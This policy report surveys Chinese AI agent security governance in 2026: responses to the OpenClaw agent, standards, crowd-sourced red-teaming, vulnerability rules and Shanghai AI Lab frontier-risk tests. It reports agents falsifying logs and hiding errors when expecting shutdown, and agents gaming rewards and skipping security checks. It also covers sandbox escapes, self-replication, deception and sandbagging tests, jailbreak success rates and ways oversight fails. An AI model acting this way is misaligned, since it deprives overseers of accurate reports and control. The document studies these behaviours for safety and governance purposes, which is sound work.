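Chinese agencies had to deal with these problems in early 2026, when OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread rapidly in China. People ran it on their own computers or on cloud servers, often with access to their files and accounts.

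The industry ministry's National Vulnerability Database was the first to react, warning on 5 February of "relatively high security risks" in certain versions, much as it might for any other program. In mid-March CNCERT issued a broader warning that covered prompt injection through web pages, malicious plug-ins, known vulnerabilities and the agent's misreading of what users want, which a software update will not prevent.

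A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after OpenClaw's lobster logo, and warned that the agent could spread misinformation. The manual's title was viewed more than a million times on the social network RedNote. WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times, which is unusual for a security notice.

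TC260 then released a draft practice guide that covered choosing a cloud environment and installing, configuring, using and removing OpenClaw. In July it published a final guide for companies on deploying and using agents, which appears to be the finished version of the draft. The final guide is only advisory, and it came about five months after the first warning, which is fast for a standards committee.

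The industry alliance AIIA, which had already organised agent safety commitments by 13 companies, concentrated on cloud providers, collecting examples of good practice and running security tests. This focus was sensible because nobody can inspect every laptop, but one provider can change the default settings for thousands of users.

Researchers also responded. CAICT and two universities disclosed and patched a vulnerability, Beijing-AISI released a tool for auditing OpenClaw's security, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory observed OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

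### TC260's agent report and Appendix 2

In spring 2026 TC260 published a 90-page report on agent safety. It groups the risks by four capabilities (perception, planning, memory and action) and matches 11 threats with countermeasures. Most of the threats are near-term operational problems, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and cascading failures, in which one fault sets off others.

TC260 proposes eight standards in the report and gives six of them priority for the next one to two years. The first on the list is a basic security framework, which AI Safety in China also expects to appear first. The priorities also include standards for security testing, connections between agents, collaboration among agents and the classification of applications. The testing standard would probably matter most to buyers, who otherwise have to compare results from each laboratory's own method.

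Version 3.0 of TC260's governance framework followed in September, with an "Agentic AI risk management framework" as Appendix 2. In the main text, TC260 sorts agent risks into four groups, shown here with invented examples.

| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | A thief uses an agent's login to open the payroll |
| Reasoning and planning | An agent told to free up disk space deletes the only backup |
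| Tool calls and execution | A tampered currency tool returns a false rate, and the agent overpays a supplier |
| Memory | An agent stores one client's details and reveals them to another |

The groups differ slightly from those in the spring report. Identity and permissions replace perception, and injected instructions are listed under general model defects. This makes the list more useful to inspectors, because looking up an agent's permissions is much easier than judging how well it perceives a web page.

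The framework covers an agent's whole life cycle, which 虎嗅网 breaks down into design, deployment, instructions, planning, tool calls, memory, output and retirement. Retirement is easy to neglect, but if a company leaves a retired agent's password active, an attacker may be able to use the account for months.

### The interconnection standards

The market regulator, SAMR, released seven national standards on connecting agents in June 2026. They cover overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, agent descriptions, discovery, interaction and tool use (赵, 2026, *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布*).

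For example, a company's AI purchasing agent might need a contract translated. It would search for agents whose descriptions include translation, check the identity code of a suitable one and send it the contract. The translation agent could then call a legal dictionary through a standard interface. If the contract later leaked, the identity codes would help investigators find out which agents had handled it.

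The connectivity standard for AI agents has a largely commercial purpose. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, reports that it should let companies use standard components, spend less on development and launch products sooner. In September CNNIC, which manages China's .cn internet addresses, opened a supporting platform that lets agents prove their identity through the domain name system and digital certificates.

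Verifying an agent's identity does not determine what it may do. Suppose a user gives a personal agent 5,000 yuan for a flight, and that agent passes the job to a travel agent, which calls a payment agent. 虎嗅网 proposes that each agent in such a chain may pass on no more authority than it has, written as authority(child) ⊆ authority(parent). The payment agent could then spend 5,000 yuan on the flight but could not spend 6,000 or pay for a hotel.

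The standards have not yet solved the problems of risks passing from agent to agent and of companies recognising identities from one another's systems. In September, Ant Group's head of agent security said that companies still struggled with both.

### Final documents, drafts and plans

No mandatory standard specifically for agent security is in force. The only one known to be in development is *Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications*, which the Standardization Administration approved as a project in July 2026. According to Xinhua, it covers agents offered to the public, and China Mobile, the electronics standards institute CESI and CNCERT are leading the work. The normal 24-month limit would give them until July 2028 to finish the final draft, though a standards expert at the September forum said they were speeding up.

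| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Force |
|---|---|---|
| TC260's 90-page report (spring 2026) | Final | Research with proposals for standards |
| Government opinions on agents (May 2026) | Final | Policy direction |
| Seven interconnection standards (June 2026) | Final | Apparently voluntary |
| Guide to AI assistants from Xinhua's website and CAICT (June 2026) | Final | Voluntary |
| TC260 practice guide on agents (July 2026) | Final | Advice |
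| Framework 3.0, including Appendix 2 (September 2026) | Final | Voluntary |
| *Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications* | In drafting | Mandatory once in force |
| Two group standards, on agent identity and on security during operation | Projects started in September 2026 | Voluntary |

The interconnection standards are probably voluntary, because Xinhua described the July project as the world's first mandatory national standard on agent security. In the May opinions, the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry wrote that an agent's actions must not exceed what the user has authorised. This principle is clear, but it does not include a method for testing whether an agent complies.

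The industry ministry has sought comments on plans for two more industry standards, according to DoNews' *AI智能体标准立项，安全治理从模型走向接口协议* (2026). One covers the security of the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to outside tools, and the other covers agent interfaces.

More detailed tests are beginning to appear. The June guide grades an assistant's protection from L1, basic compliance, to L5, resistance to advanced and persistent attackers. Assessors review documents, check settings and try to break in. The guide also requires a person to review every financial transaction. Xinhua has an interest in the guide's advice, since the guide recommends authoritative knowledge bases and Xinhua promotes its news archive as one.

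China Mobile employees have proposed a broader set of tests to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet protocols. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets out four dimensions and 55 metrics, with static, dynamic and attack-defence tests. The draft has no official standing and expires on 6 January 2027. But China Mobile is helping to lead work on the mandatory standard, so some of the metrics may well reappear there.

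Agents may also get their own filing procedure. Legal Daily's *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (2026) reports that a new national plan calls for better assessment and filing of agents. A filing that recorded only an agent's permissions at launch would soon be out of date. Regulators would have to either require a new assessment whenever a provider added a powerful tool or set limits that applied to every tool the agent might use.

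### Loss of control or ordinary cybersecurity

Most of these measures are ordinary cybersecurity practices that system administrators used long before AI agents existed, such as limiting accounts, keeping logs and isolating risky programs. Two measures in TC260's report go somewhat further. One limits an agent's autonomy and scope of behaviour, and the other provides mechanisms for intervening in a running system. AI Safety in China interprets these two measures as a sign of some concern about loss of human control.

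Chinese experts also use "loss of control" (*shikong*) more loosely than frontier researchers usually do. According to Xinhua, Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of the industry ministry, says the risk from agents has widened from technical faults to "loss of control over decisions". He means that an error or disturbance may lead an agent to act in ways people did not expect. That could describe a mistaken hotel booking as well as a model that resists shutdown, so a standard that uses the term does not necessarily cover resistance to shutdown.

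Ordinary security can still protect against the severe cases. A payment limit outside the model works the same way whether an attacker has tricked the agent, the agent has made a mistake, or it is pursuing a goal nobody gave it. This is a strong argument for starting with permissions, because engineers can enforce them now without first working out a model's goals.

A limit such as a sandbox fails to protect if the agent can get past it, as the models in TC260's examples did when they broke out of their test environments. A company that relies on a sandbox should have a highly capable agent try to escape from it, using the same tools the agent will have in deployment. No Chinese agent standard is known to require this yet.

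Human intervention is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. 虎嗅网 argues that people who have to approve every step will soon click "allow" without reading. It recommends reserving approval for serious actions and letting people interrupt the agent, undo its work or withdraw a single permission. These measures would work well for a faulty travel-booking agent, but less well for an agent that hides what it has done.

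Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile tested ten leading models in dilemmas where only a malicious action would complete the task. According to AI Safety in China, eight of the models misbehaved more than 65% of the time. Some agents that expected a shutdown falsified logs and concealed errors. Stronger reasoning made the misbehaviour more open but did not reduce it. The researchers designed the dilemmas to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in everyday use. But a supervisor who reads only logs that the agent can edit may see no reason to step in.

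Recovery tools can have a similar weakness. AIR, a system from Tianjin University, detected and repaired agent failures with over 90% success in tests. It guides the agent through the repair using the agent's own tools. This makes sense after an accident but would be risky if the agent were resisting correction.

A speaker at the October conference proposed four limits that address the central problem more directly. Under these limits, an AI may plan, improve itself, use resources and call tools, but it may not rewrite its final goals, approve its own upgrades, acquire more resources or widen its permissions. Access controls can largely enforce the limits on resources and permissions, and a company can require a person to approve upgrades. The limit on goals is much harder to test, because a model could pursue a different goal without any change in its permissions.

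Like the filing rules, the mandatory standard will not cover agents that developers use only internally, even though the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were internal.

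## Government-organised red-teaming competitions and attack-defence exercises

Chinese government bodies sometimes organise outside attacks on developers' AI models. The main example is a national crowd-test in 2025, in which 559 independent hackers found 281 flaws in 15 commercial AI products. Chinese rules do not require developers to open their models to regular outside attack.

In a crowd-test, an organiser invites many hackers to attack a list of products for a limited time and collects the flaws they find. Chinese hackers had been doing this to ordinary software since the early 2010s, and sites such as WooYun published flaws submitted by volunteers. WooYun went offline in 2016 amid reports that police had detained its founder, and later platforms have stayed closer to the authorities.

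Hacking contests offer prizes for breaking a target in front of judges. One of the best known, the Tianfu Cup, began in Chengdu in 2018, the year official pressure led Chinese teams to stop competing in foreign contests such as Pwn2Own. Large models have since become targets too. In a 2024 challenge run by Ant Group and the China Society of Image and Graphics, contestants wrote prompts to make image generators produce harmful pictures. The organisers wanted to use the results to strengthen the models' defences.

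Since 2016, the Ministry of Public Security has run a yearly attack-defence exercise called *Huwang* (护网, "protect the network"), in which authorised teams attack the live networks of organisations such as power companies and banks. Attackers score by taking control of a system or reaching protected data, and defenders score by detecting and tracing them. These networks can include AI services, but an attack on one can succeed even if the model works as intended, for example by stealing the password to the database behind a hospital's chatbot.

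### The 2025 crowd-test

CNCERT, the national emergency response centre, announced the crowd-test results in September 2025, during the annual cybersecurity week. The tested products came from ten Chinese companies. Of the 281 flaws found, 177 (63%) were specific to large models, and the other 104 were ordinary software flaws.

The model-specific flaws included prompt injection, improper output and information leaks. Another type, "unlimited consumption", lets an attacker tie up a provider's computers with requests that require excessive computation.

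CNCERT named some products with relatively few flaws, including Tencent's Hunyuan, Baidu's Ernie Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi app. Products had about 19 flaws on average, but CNCERT did not name the worst products or publish a count for each, so buyers cannot look up a given product's result, as with CAICT's anonymous results.

Even a full table of counts would need careful reading, because the number of flaws found depends on how hard people look. A famous chatbot may attract the best hackers and so have more known flaws than an obscure one with weaker defences.

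Organisers could correct for some of this by comparing what different testers find. If they split a product's testers into two groups, and one finds 12 flaws and the other 10, with 6 flaws on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. The groups have found 16 different flaws between them, so about four probably remain. The estimate assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, and it will be too low if some are much harder.

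### The 2026 events

There is no public sign of a second national crowd-test of models in 2026. *2026年国家网络安全宣传周开幕* (王 and 萧, 2026) lists the main results released at the opening of that year's cybersecurity week in September, which include tests of AI applied to cybersecurity but no crowd-test. Xinhua's round-up of the week describes exhibits of model guardrails and a platform for supervising agents, but does not mention a crowd-test either. A smaller or unpublicised round could still have taken place.

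Participants in the 2025 crowd-test looked for weaknesses in AI products, whereas a test of AI for cybersecurity measures how well AI can protect other systems. Such a test may reveal more about a model's hacking ability, since a system that is good at finding flaws to repair is usually good at finding flaws to exploit.

Companies have automated much of the search for software vulnerabilities. 财经网's *360发布AI安全报告* (2026), which carries publicity from the security firm 360, reports that the firm's AI agent had found 3,432 vulnerabilities by June 2026. Regulators had confirmed 105 of them, about 3%. The rest may include duplicates, false alarms, and real flaws that were awaiting review or that 360 reported only to vendors. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* says a Chinese firm's claims approach the scale of those for Mythos, an Anthropic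 model known for finding flaws.

A future crowd-test may therefore attract far more reports than 559 people could write, and checking them would then take the most time.

### From a report to a repair

Suppose a tester finds that a company's AI assistant will reveal another user's files after reading a specially written document. (The example is invented, and organisers differ in how they handle the details.)

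The tester submits a description of the leak, the steps to reproduce it and evidence that they worked. Reviewers repeat the steps, discard duplicates and score the report by severity. Gaining access to a stranger's files would normally score far higher than getting the assistant to write something rude. The vendor then receives the details, fixes the product and has someone retest it. The flaw may also be listed in a state vulnerability database so that other users know to update.

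The reviewers have a harder job with a language model than with ordinary software, because the same prompt can produce different answers. In *China Chatbot 26*, Colville asked a DeepSeek model the same question about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes five times. Three answers repeated the Party line and two were fairly neutral. If a flaw appears in 40% of attempts, a reviewer who tries once will miss it 60% of the time. Five independent attempts would reduce that to about 8% (0.6⁵).

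Repairs to the model are also less certain than repairs to the assistant's code. An engineer can fix a faulty permission check in the code and test that it works. If the model follows instructions in a malicious document, the company may have to retrain it or add a filter, and a slightly different document may still cause the same failure.

360 found 23 flaws in OpenClaw and ten products derived from it, 12 of them rated high-risk or worse. The company warns in its report that products built on a shared framework can inherit one another's flaws, so a fix to the framework may protect only the products whose makers install it. 360 also reported 13 previously unknown flaws in Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, of which the project had confirmed 12 and repaired five.

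In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that more than a third lacked established arrangements for receiving such reports. A government organiser can partly make up for this by contacting the vendor directly, and Chinese companies have good reason to respond to CNCERT.

### The 2021 reporting rule

The *Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* require a vendor that learns of a security flaw in its product to report it within two days to the vulnerability platform of the industry ministry (MIIT). The platform passes the information to CNCERT and to a notification centre under the Ministry of Public Security. MIIT, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued the provisions in July 2021, and they took effect that September.

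The rule requires vendors to report flaws to MIIT but only encourages independent researchers to do so. It also restricts what researchers may do with a flaw. They generally may not publish it before the vendor has a fix, may not release tools for exploiting it, and may not give unpublished details to any foreign organisation or individual other than the vendor.

The rule still allows Chinese researchers to report flaws to foreign vendors. In October 2026, according to the technology outlet 爱范儿, Microsoft credited "Yuki Chen using GLM from z.ai" for finding flaws in its products. Chen, one of China's best-known hackers, had used a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, which he then joined. Microsoft gives such credit only after it has confirmed and dealt with a flaw. If Chen had found an unpublished flaw in an American chatbot, the rule would have let him report it to the developer but not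 to a foreign safety institute.

The rule applies less clearly to jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safeguards. A bug that exposes users' files is plainly a security flaw in a product, but a prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to pick a lock may count as a flaw or merely as bad output. If every successful jailbreak counted, a large developer would have to send reports to MIIT constantly.

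MIIT suspended Alibaba Cloud from a cybersecurity partnership for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about a severe flaw in Log4j, a very widely used piece of software. An Alibaba Cloud engineer had found the flaw in late 2021 and reported it to the foundation that maintains Log4j.

### Repair or espionage

The rule is officially meant to get flaws fixed before criminals learn of them. Central reporting lets officials warn hospitals or power companies that use a faulty product, and the limits on publication deny attackers ready-made instructions. Both are ordinary aims of vulnerability policy. Since September 2026, the European Union has also required vendors to quickly report flaws that attackers are already exploiting, while China's rule also covers flaws that nobody has exploited yet.

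Foreign researchers worry that Chinese intelligence services see those unused flaws before vendors fix them. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how information from MIIT's platform reaches CNCERT, whose partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that Chinese state hackers' increased use of previously unknown flaws probably reflected the rule's first full year in effect.

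Microsoft's inference is plausible but hard to check, since hackers can also find flaws themselves or buy them. An older case links a contest entry to spying more directly. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2021 that an iPhone attack that won a prize at the 2018 Tianfu Cup was soon used to spy on Uyghurs. This happened before the rule existed, so flaws can also reach the state in other ways.

Some organisations involved in AI security testing have also been linked to state intelligence or hacking. In December 2025 the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which foreign researchers link to the Ministry of State Security, released a white paper on testing AI for security risks. *永信至诚深度参编《人工智能安全风险测评(2025 年)》白皮书正式发布*, a participating company's account published by 环球网, describes the white paper as guidance for government departments, companies and testers. The company, Integrity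 Technology Group, has connected more than 60 AI models to its testing platform. The US Treasury sanctioned it in January 2025 over its alleged role in state-backed hacking, which the company denies.

A crowd-test's usefulness to spies depends on the flaws it finds. A jailbreak of a Chinese chatbot has little intelligence value, particularly because the authorities can already demand information from the company that runs it. A flaw in OpenClaw would be much more useful, because people abroad also give the agent access to their files and accounts. Ordinary software flaws around a model are therefore the strongest reason for concern, and the model's tendency to say forbidden things is the weakest.

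At a conference in June 2026, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, told the Global Times that China must find and repair its own security flaws before others find them. He said that without a new response to Mythos, foreign attackers could see into Chinese networks while China could not see into theirs. Several security firms and infrastructure operators used the conference to launch "Rock Shield", a joint repair scheme similar to Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Zhou sells security products, so he has a commercial interest in raising the alarm, but the case for faster repair does not depend on his figures.

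### What the hackers are looking for

The crowd-test and the network exercises reward results that a judge can verify in minutes, such as a leaked file, a stolen password or a forbidden answer. They are therefore good at finding jailbreaks, leaks and software flaws, as well as combinations of small faults that a company's own testers did not think of.

A dangerous answer is harder to judge, because only an expert can tell whether the instructions would work. The data company Dongbi and the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics partly checked this in a private test of 38 Chinese and foreign models, published in July 2026. China Science Daily reports that they used 313 high-risk science questions and compared the answers with scientific papers and encyclopedia entries.

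| Form of the request | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Direct | 7.6% |
| Emotional appeal with examples | 26.5% |
| Emotional appeal | 30.7% |
| Planted opening words | 43.4% |
| Invented scenario | 51.3% |
| Invented scenario with examples | 53.8% |

A test of direct questions would have missed most of these failures. Of the answers the models gave, 55.1% were both fairly reliable and open to serious misuse. This is better evidence of danger than a refusal rate, but agreement with published papers does not prove that a person could carry out the instructions.

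Crowd-tests are least suited to detecting deception. Participants earn points by making a model do something visible, but a model that hides an ability produces an ordinary poor answer, which nobody would submit. Detecting concealment requires running the same model under different conditions and comparing the results over days, often with access to the model's internal workings. Few people would do that for a prize that goes to whoever reports a flaw first.

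Chinese agent standards lack a sandbox-escape test. Competition organisers could add one by paying testers who get an agent out of an isolated copy of a company network. The public security ministry's exercises already have rules for authorised attacks, judges and records of each team's moves. If an AI team competed under those rules, on a copy of the network rather than the live one, officials could also compare its hacking ability directly with that of professionals.

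## The Shanghai AI Laboratory's Frontier AI Risk Management Framework and its test reports

The Shanghai AI Laboratory tests whether models can hide their abilities or copy themselves to another computer, which hacking contests rarely reveal. In July 2025, it and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe AI risks, along with a report that applied the framework to 18 models. None crossed a "red line", the laboratory's term for an intolerable threshold. The laboratory published a second test report in February 2026 and version 2.0 of the framework that July.

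The framework is voluntary. The laboratory says the framework "serves as a guideline for general-purpose AI model developers" (quoted in Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, 2025).

### The AI-45° Law

The idea behind the framework is the "AI-45° Law", which the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, presented at Shanghai's World AI Conference in 2024. Zhou proposed that developers should improve a model's safety at the same pace as its capability. The name refers to a graph of safety against capability, where equal progress in both produces a line at 45 degrees.

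The AI-45° Law is a goal, despite its name. Nobody can measure the angle, because capability and safety have no common unit and rescaling either axis would change the slope.

The more practical part of *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) is a proposed set of warning thresholds, or "yellow lines", that a model would reach before it became intolerably dangerous. Models below these lines would need only basic testing, while those above would need stricter checks and safeguards. The paper presents this as an extension of existing company policies such as Anthropic's.

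At the 2025 conference, Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the national economic planning agency, cited the slogan as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety.

### How the framework sorts risks

The framework has six stages: risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. It covers misuse, accidents, loss of control and systemic risks, which arise from the way AI systems interact with society. To judge how a particular harm could come about, the developer looks at three things, which the laboratory abbreviates to E-T-C:

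- the deployment environment (E), meaning where people use the model and under what restrictions
- the threat source (T), meaning whoever or whatever could set off the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or the model itself
- the enabling capability (C), meaning what the model can do that makes the harm possible.

A model that is good at finding software flaws would pose little danger if a bank's security team ran it on an isolated copy of the bank's network. If the developer put the same model on a public website without checking who was using it, criminals would become a threat source, although the model's abilities would not have changed.

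A red line marks an unacceptable outcome. A yellow line is an early warning, usually a concrete threat scenario that could lead to that outcome. The lines divide models into three zones.

| Zone | Position | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Deploy as usual and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | Past the yellow line but short of the red line | Strengthen safeguards and control deployment |
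| Red | Past the red line | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is low enough |

A model can therefore stay short of every red line and still be too dangerous for an ordinary release.

### A biological risk, from threat to decision

Suppose a company has trained a model that is unusually good at biology. (The company and its scores are invented.) It first identifies a threat, in this case a person with some laboratory training who keeps failing to grow a dangerous pathogen. The main obstacle for this person is practical troubleshooting, so the company should monitor the model's ability to help with that.

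The company then needs thresholds. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), one of the framework's red lines for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". A sensible yellow line would be the ability to tell a non-specialist why an experiment failed.

The framework prescribes benchmarks for the analysis, such as WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which tests research skills such as working with laboratory protocols. The model scores 85% on both. The company also considers who will have access to the model and what they will be able to do through the service.

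The evaluation finds that the model has passed the yellow line but finds no proof that it has crossed the red line, so the model goes into the yellow zone.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the mitigations that version 2.0 recommends for this zone. The company should check users' identities, restrict what they can enter and what the model can return, and oversee where customers deploy it. The company then assesses the remaining risk and adds safeguards until that risk is acceptable. Governance covers who makes and reviews these decisions. For instance, a risk committee might reopen the case if someone finds a way around the filters.

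The hardest step is deciding which risk zone an 85% score belongs in. The score does not show how many more people could now produce a pathogen, and even a microbiology textbook lowers barriers slightly. The company could learn more by giving volunteers a harmless laboratory task, half of them with the model and half without it, and comparing how many succeed. That would cost far more than a multiple-choice test, but it would measure how much the model lowers barriers, which is what the red line concerns.

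### The first report, July 2025

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models available by 10 July 2025, including DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and several versions of Llama and Qwen. Thirteen had open weights. The laboratory first measured the models' general abilities on 12 benchmarks, using its own OpenCompass platform and Inspect, a tool from the British AI safety institute. It then tested them in seven areas of risk.

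| Risk area | What the laboratory tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Finding hidden "flags" on servers; turning a software flaw into a working attack | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biology and chemistry | Troubleshooting laboratory protocols; hazardous knowledge and willingness to refuse | Yellow zone not ruled out for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people and other models through conversation | Most models yellow |
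| Strategic deception | Lying under pressure; deliberately underperforming in tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Appearing to follow the developer's goal while pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Installing a working copy on another machine without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
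| Collusion | Several agents working together to defraud a target | No zone |

The laboratory did not assign collusion a zone because collusion is a systemic risk, which depends on more than a model's capability. It also noticed that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion gradually worsened in newer models.

For biology and chemistry, the laboratory wrote that it could not rule out most models being in the yellow zone, and that any further claim would require detailed threat modelling and in-depth assessment. Its tests gave a higher risk rating for hazardous biological knowledge than for troubleshooting protocols. The lower rating is somewhat reassuring, because someone who knows which pathogens are dangerous may still be unable to grow one. But a cautious developer would have used yellow-zone safeguards until it knew more.

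The good result for uncontrolled research provides little evidence about self-improving AI, which TC260 named as a concern in version 3.0 of its governance framework. The test concerned hidden goals, and a model could pass it honestly while being very good at designing its own successor.

### Version 1.5 and the cyber benchmark

Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated five of the report's seven areas. It lists 13 models, seven of them with open weights, chosen from those available by 31 January 2026. It did not update biology and chemistry, so there has been no known new round of testing since July 2025 in the area the laboratory had been least certain about.

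For cyber offence, the laboratory added 17 scenarios to PACEbench, a benchmark of simulated attacks, for a total of 32. The agents could use scanners and other hacking tools, and had up to five attempts at each task.

| Type of target | Tasks | Weight in total score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine with one known flaw | 17 | 20% | 0.590 |
| Several machines, often including safe ones | 7 | 30% | 0.370 |
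| A chain of machines, each reached through the last | 5 | 30% | 0.133 |
| A machine behind an up-to-date web firewall | 3 | 20% | 0.333 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest total, 0.335 out of 1, followed by GPT-5.2 with 0.280. The best Chinese model, Qwen3-Max, scored 0.190.

The agents were fairly good at common attacks such as SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form. They did worse when vulnerable machines were mixed with safe ones, because they wasted effort on the safe ones. In the hardest chain, which combined three flaws across two networks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-3-Pro got into the first machine but no further. These limits apply to models from January 2026, but by late 2026 the best models can break into well-defended networks by themselves.

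The firewall results are less clear. Liu and colleagues write that no model beat any of the firewalls, but their table gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 a score of 0.333 each, which would normally mean one success in three. The laboratory's web summary, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, repeats the claim that every model failed, but says under the table that only reasoning models succeeded, although it lists MiniMax-M2.1 as a standard model.

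Partial credit might explain the contradiction, since some models scored 0.067 on the five chained tasks, which is impossible if each task is scored 0 or 1. Alternatively, some of the text may be left over from an earlier round, since the conclusion mentions seven models and the table has ten. The contradiction matters for a risk assessment because an agent that can get past a current firewall threatens many more real websites than one that can't.

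Because there are only three firewall tasks, a single success also adds 0.067 to a model's total, which is more than two-fifths of MiniMax-M2.1's score of 0.153.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are consistently the more dangerous attackers. The four models they class as reasoning models took the top four places. But they class Gemini-3-Pro as a standard model in their model list and discuss it as a reasoning model in the chapter on persuasion. If it is a reasoning model, the pattern is not fully consistent, because GLM-4.7, a standard model, scored slightly higher than Gemini-3-Pro.

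The laboratory also tested a defence in which one AI agent attacks a web application and reports the flaw, a second agent repairs the code, and the first attacks again. A repair counted as a success only if the attack failed and the application still worked. The success rate reached 90% after five rounds. In a comparison system whose agents cooperated, up to 60% of repairs disrupted the service. The competing agents caused no disruptions and used over 18% less text.

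### Persuasion between models

The February report includes two experiments in which one model tried to influence another. In the first, the persuading model argued for a position, and the laboratory measured how far the other model's opinion moved. In the second, the persuading model tried to change the other model's vote.

| Model | Cyber score | Shifted an opinion | Manipulated a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
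| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.335 | 98.8% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.280 | 82.6% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.190 | 95.5% | 87.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 0.170 | 82.2% | 94.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.166 | 97.1% | 83.6% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.161 | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.153 | 95.3% | 68.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.075 | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.063 | 89.0% | 71.4% |
| Grok-4 | 0.012 | 92.2% | 79.2% |

ByteDance's Doubao was the least successful model at shifting opinions but the most successful at manipulating votes, so a single rating for persuasion would hide this difference. Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, performed poorly at hacking but changed more than 90% of votes.

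The opinion figures make the effect look larger than it was, because any movement in the intended direction counted as a success. The average shift, which is more informative, ranged from 2.69 for GPT-5.2 to 5.21 for Gemini-3-Pro.

The targets were also unusually easy to persuade. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a "compliance-obedience bias", which they trace to training that rewards models for pleasing users. The results are therefore better evidence about agents that negotiate with other agents than about people. For evidence about people, the laboratory relies on its earlier experiments, in which models discussed nine controversial topics with human participants. The more capable models were generally more persuasive.

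To make models harder to persuade, the laboratory used 9,566 records of how people respond to persuasion attempts. It first trained two older Qwen models to imitate how people resist, then rewarded them for keeping to positions they held strongly. The average opinion shift fell by 49% in the larger model, from 3.29 to 1.68. Liu and colleagues report a 62% reduction for the smaller one, from 3.56 to 1.34, but their eight individual results before training average 3.33, which implies a reduction of about 60%. Neither model lost general ability.

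This training protects an AI system against manipulation but does not make Gemini-3-Pro less persuasive to people. Similarly, the cyber defence repairs websites but leaves the attacking model as capable as before. Both defences are useful, but neither would move a dangerous model from the yellow zone to the green one unless the developer could also count on potential victims using it.

### Corrupted data, changing agents and self-replication

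The laboratory also studied how models become deceptive by accident. Earlier researchers had found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, could make it dishonest about unrelated subjects. Liu and colleagues found that this could happen when only 1% to 5% of the training examples were bad. Reducing the share of bad examples improved honesty only slightly, but they still recommend keeping that share as low as possible.

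China's pre-release standard allows up to 4% of manually sampled training data to fail inspection. This limit is not directly comparable with the experiment's figure, because the standard mainly covers illegal and harmful content, while the experiment used misleading examples in a later stage of training. But the experiment suggests that even a small percentage of bad data can be harmful. An inspector looking for banned political content would probably not notice subtly faulty code.

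Another set of tests covered "misevolution", in which an agent becomes less safe as it adds to its own memory and tools. For example, an agent might skip a security check, finish faster, get a good rating, and save skipping the check as a useful method to repeat. Or it might write a small program with a security hole and keep using it in later jobs. Nobody has retrained the model in these cases, so a certificate from its original test would still look valid.

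Liu and colleagues found that agents kept exploiting their reward systems and reusing unsafe tools at "non-negligible levels". Safety reminders in the agents' instructions gave only superficial protection. These findings support the case for limits outside the model, such as the gateways that check an agent's tool calls, and for retesting agents after a period of use.

The result from Moltbook, the social network for agents, was more encouraging. The laboratory observed whether OpenClaw agents picked up unsafe behaviour from other agents' posts, and concluded that taking part "may not lead to degradation of safety performance". The cautious wording is justified because OpenClaw had become popular only shortly before the report came out in mid-February, so the agents had little time to change.

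To self-replicate, an agent has to copy a model's weights, software and everything else the model needs to run onto another machine without human help. The 2026 report adds a scenario with limited computing resources and a constant threat of termination. This is closer to a real escape, in which an agent could not expect to find a powerful, unused server. The threat also lets testers see whether an agent starts copying itself to survive, not just whether it can do so when instructed.

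### Version 2.0 and open-weight models

Version 2.0 of the framework has red lines for cyber offence, biology, chemistry, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. Deception, self-replication and uncontrolled research were separate areas in the first test report and now probably come under loss of control.

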